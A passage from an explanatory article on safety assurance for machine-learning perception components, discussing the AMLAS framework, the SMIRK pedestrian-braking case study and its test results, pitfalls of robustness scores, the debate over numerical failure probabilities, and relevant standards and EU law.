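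This verification set deliberately contains a larger share of difficult images than the classifier would meet in use, so the error rate on it does not estimate the probability of failure in use. The same is true of a count of failures found by a guided search.

The 2025 version keeps the six stages but increases the number of activities from 17 to 18. Its deployment stage has separate steps for recording assumptions about the target system and for checking that the hardware and software match them. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

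Paterson and colleagues also distinguish between online monitoring after release, which checks whether the component meets its requirements while it runs, and offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements are still suitable. For example, clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue, an error that a monitor checking only the diagnosis would have missed.

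The journal version also reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, driving and wildfire detection. It leaves open how to define precise safety metrics, how to justify data requirements, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

### SMIRK, a completed public case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. They published the software, the data and the whole safety case for its learned component. They limited the domain to rural single-lane roads in clear daytime weather, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

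A radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a runtime monitor compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the two differ too much, so that the car does not brake hard for a traffic cone. The car brakes only if the detection passes both the monitor and some simple plausibility rules.

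Engineers who had not helped to develop the network tested it on 208,884 new images. The table gives the main requirements and results.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
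| Groups of five successive images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The percentages in the first row count images without a pedestrian in the total. Without those images, the system with the monitor finds about 98% of pedestrians.)

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements. But they checked the last row against a limit of 3%, although their written requirement allows only 1%. By the written requirement, the system with the monitor fails on repeated misses, and the network alone fails on false detections.

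The monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23, but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. This trade-off may be reasonable, since Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract unnecessary emergency braking. The safety case would be stronger if it compared the expected harm from the two kinds of error.

The limits also have no direct link to an accident rate. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues checked by experiment that it suited their system. The aircraft calculation described earlier, by contrast, started with a permitted rate of harm and derived a limit on errors from it.

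The test has many images, but they include only three human figures, each in 616 scripted scenarios, so the results give little evidence about people who look different from those three.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, but in two of them it still hit the pedestrian, despite recognising the pedestrian at once. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact.

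The 25 scenarios can't cover every pair of test conditions, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Six kinds of pedestrian and five directions of movement form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The only scenario with a pedestrian moving straight towards the car ended in the worse of the two collisions.

### How a robustness score can mislead

A robustness score is relevant only if the perturbations tested resemble those the classifier meets in use. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector whose precision stays above 0.90 until simulated fog reaches a level of 0.5. If fog on the vehicle's roads never exceeds that level, the result supports the safety case. Someone therefore has to measure real fog on the same scale and check that the simulated fog looks like it. Paterson and colleagues also warn that local robustness, the usual subject of proofs,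 may not correspond to anything meaningful in the scene.

An average can also hide poor performance on a safety-critical subgroup. In the SMIRK test, the system with the monitor missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image (226 of 1,031), more than three times the general limit of 7%. Some of these people are just stepping into view, when an early warning is most useful. They appear in only 0.5% of the images, so they hardly affect the overall result.

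A second weak spot appears only when the results for men and women are compared. The only man in the verification images was a construction worker. The network alone missed him in 54 images, but adding the monitor raised this to 2,600. For the only woman, who wore business clothes, misses rose from 74 to 87. The training data contained no construction workers, so the monitor probably treated the man's appearance as unfamiliar. Once the monitor rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so these misses could continue until the car reaches him. Borg and colleagues' log of erroneous behaviour covers pedestrians at the edge of the image and distant children, but not the construction worker.

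Reusing the developers' internal test data for verification would have concealed the problem. The monitor added only about 20 misses on that data, but 2,762 on the separate verification data, which contained figures that were new to the system.

Finally, a score may count errors that have little to do with harm. In the SMIRK evaluation, a detection was false if the box around the pedestrian overlapped the correct box by less than half of their combined area. In one image, the network found the pedestrian and braking would have been the right response, but the evaluation counted a false detection because the network's box was much smaller than the correct one. The correct box was itself questionable, because a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm had probably made it much larger. A score may also count errors equally when some are more dangerous than others. The miss rate treats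 a miss at 45 metres the same as a miss at 10 metres, although the car has much less time to recover from the second.

### Whether to claim a failure probability

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case should include a numerical failure probability for the learned component. Zhao, Dong and others who developed the reliability models described earlier want one, and Pai's aircraft calculation requires one.

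The best argument for stating a classifier's failure rate as a number is that safety targets for whole systems are numbers. If a car may have only one dangerous failure in a given number of hours, engineers have to add up the contributions from the brakes, the sensors and the classifier, which they can't do if the classifier's contribution is only "low". Engineers can also check a number against data from use. If the safety case predicts one miss in 10,000 encounters and the fleet has one in 1,000, the case was wrong. The same data can't disprove a claim that the developers worked carefully, which may be true even if the classifier is dangerous.

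The opposing view is that a safety case should rely on a rigorous process and several kinds of evidence. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) treats the measured failure rate as one of four categories of evidence and argues that it will usually be insufficient alone. The measured rate matches the rate in use only if the test inputs follow the operational profile, and Burton argues that nobody can describe that profile perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

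Burton and Herd trace the difference between the two rates to three sources. The specification may be incomplete because the environment and the task are complex, the data may be inaccurate or leave out important conditions, and the model may be too complex for anyone to predict its behaviour on new inputs. These make the evidence uncertain, and a confidence interval covers only part of that uncertainty. For example, a large test might put a miss rate between 0.9% and 1.1%, allowing for chance, but the interval would be just as narrow if the test contained no children.

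Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that varied evidence depends on the same assumptions, only less visibly. A review of the training data and a robustness test both rely on someone having listed the right conditions. People also have no agreed way to tell how much each activity lowers the failure probability, so nobody knows when a team has done enough. Burton and Herd concede that it is often unclear what level of remaining risk such a mixed argument has shown, and that the answer often depends on expert judgement.

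The other side answers that different kinds of evidence can expose each other's errors. SMIRK's overall miss rate was well within its limit, but only a breakdown by type of pedestrian revealed the problem with the construction worker. A single number can also give false confidence. For instance, Dong and colleagues' model gave an upper limit of 0.490% for a classifier that misclassified 1.8% of its test points.

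How far an estimated failure rate can be trusted depends largely on how strict the target is. The aircraft sign detector needed about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, which is a large but feasible test. A target of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars would have to drive day and night for more than three years, with no change to the software, to collect that many hours. Below some failure rate, the estimate therefore has to come from a model, and it is only as good as the model's assumptions.

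In that range, it makes sense to use both approaches. The safety case can state the failure probability under certain assumptions, and the other evidence can test each assumption. This is more demanding than quoting a number or describing a process, because the regulator can see which assumption would most weaken the case if it were wrong.

Burton and Herd think a convincing safety case may be possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the model well, or if the model is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the model are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case impossible with current methods. They therefore recommend restricting where and how a system operates at first, and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates. Restrictions also make safety easier to quantify, since the operational profile of a shuttle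 on one fixed route is much easier to measure than that of a car that can go anywhere.

### What standards and law require

For road vehicles, the starting point is ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian even though the hardware has no fault. According to Burton, it requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, which engineers can divide among components such as the perception system.

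ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, data management, testing, monitoring after release and the assurance argument that connects them. It does not set a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is less formal than a full standard, and ISO must replace or withdraw it within six years.

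ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of methods. Part 2, a standard published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, for example to prove that an output stays stable throughout a range of inputs. A third part, on statistical methods, was in development in 2025. Parts 1 and 2 help engineers measure robustness, but they don't specify how much is enough for a particular use.

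In its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than law, EASA asks aviation applicants for quantified bounds on how well a model generalises, and for tests of its stability and robustness across the operational design domain. The bounds from learning theory described earlier are still much looser than the limits from an ordinary test set, so applicants will probably rely mainly on testing. EASA's proposed AI regulations were not yet final in September 2026.

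The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but many of its duties apply later. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers must also make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. The Act does not define what level of accuracy or robustness is sufficient.

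These duties were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

This timetable largely does not apply to cars and aircraft. Vehicles and aircraft that need approval under their own EU safety laws remain subject to those laws, and Article 15 of the Act does not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components under those laws.
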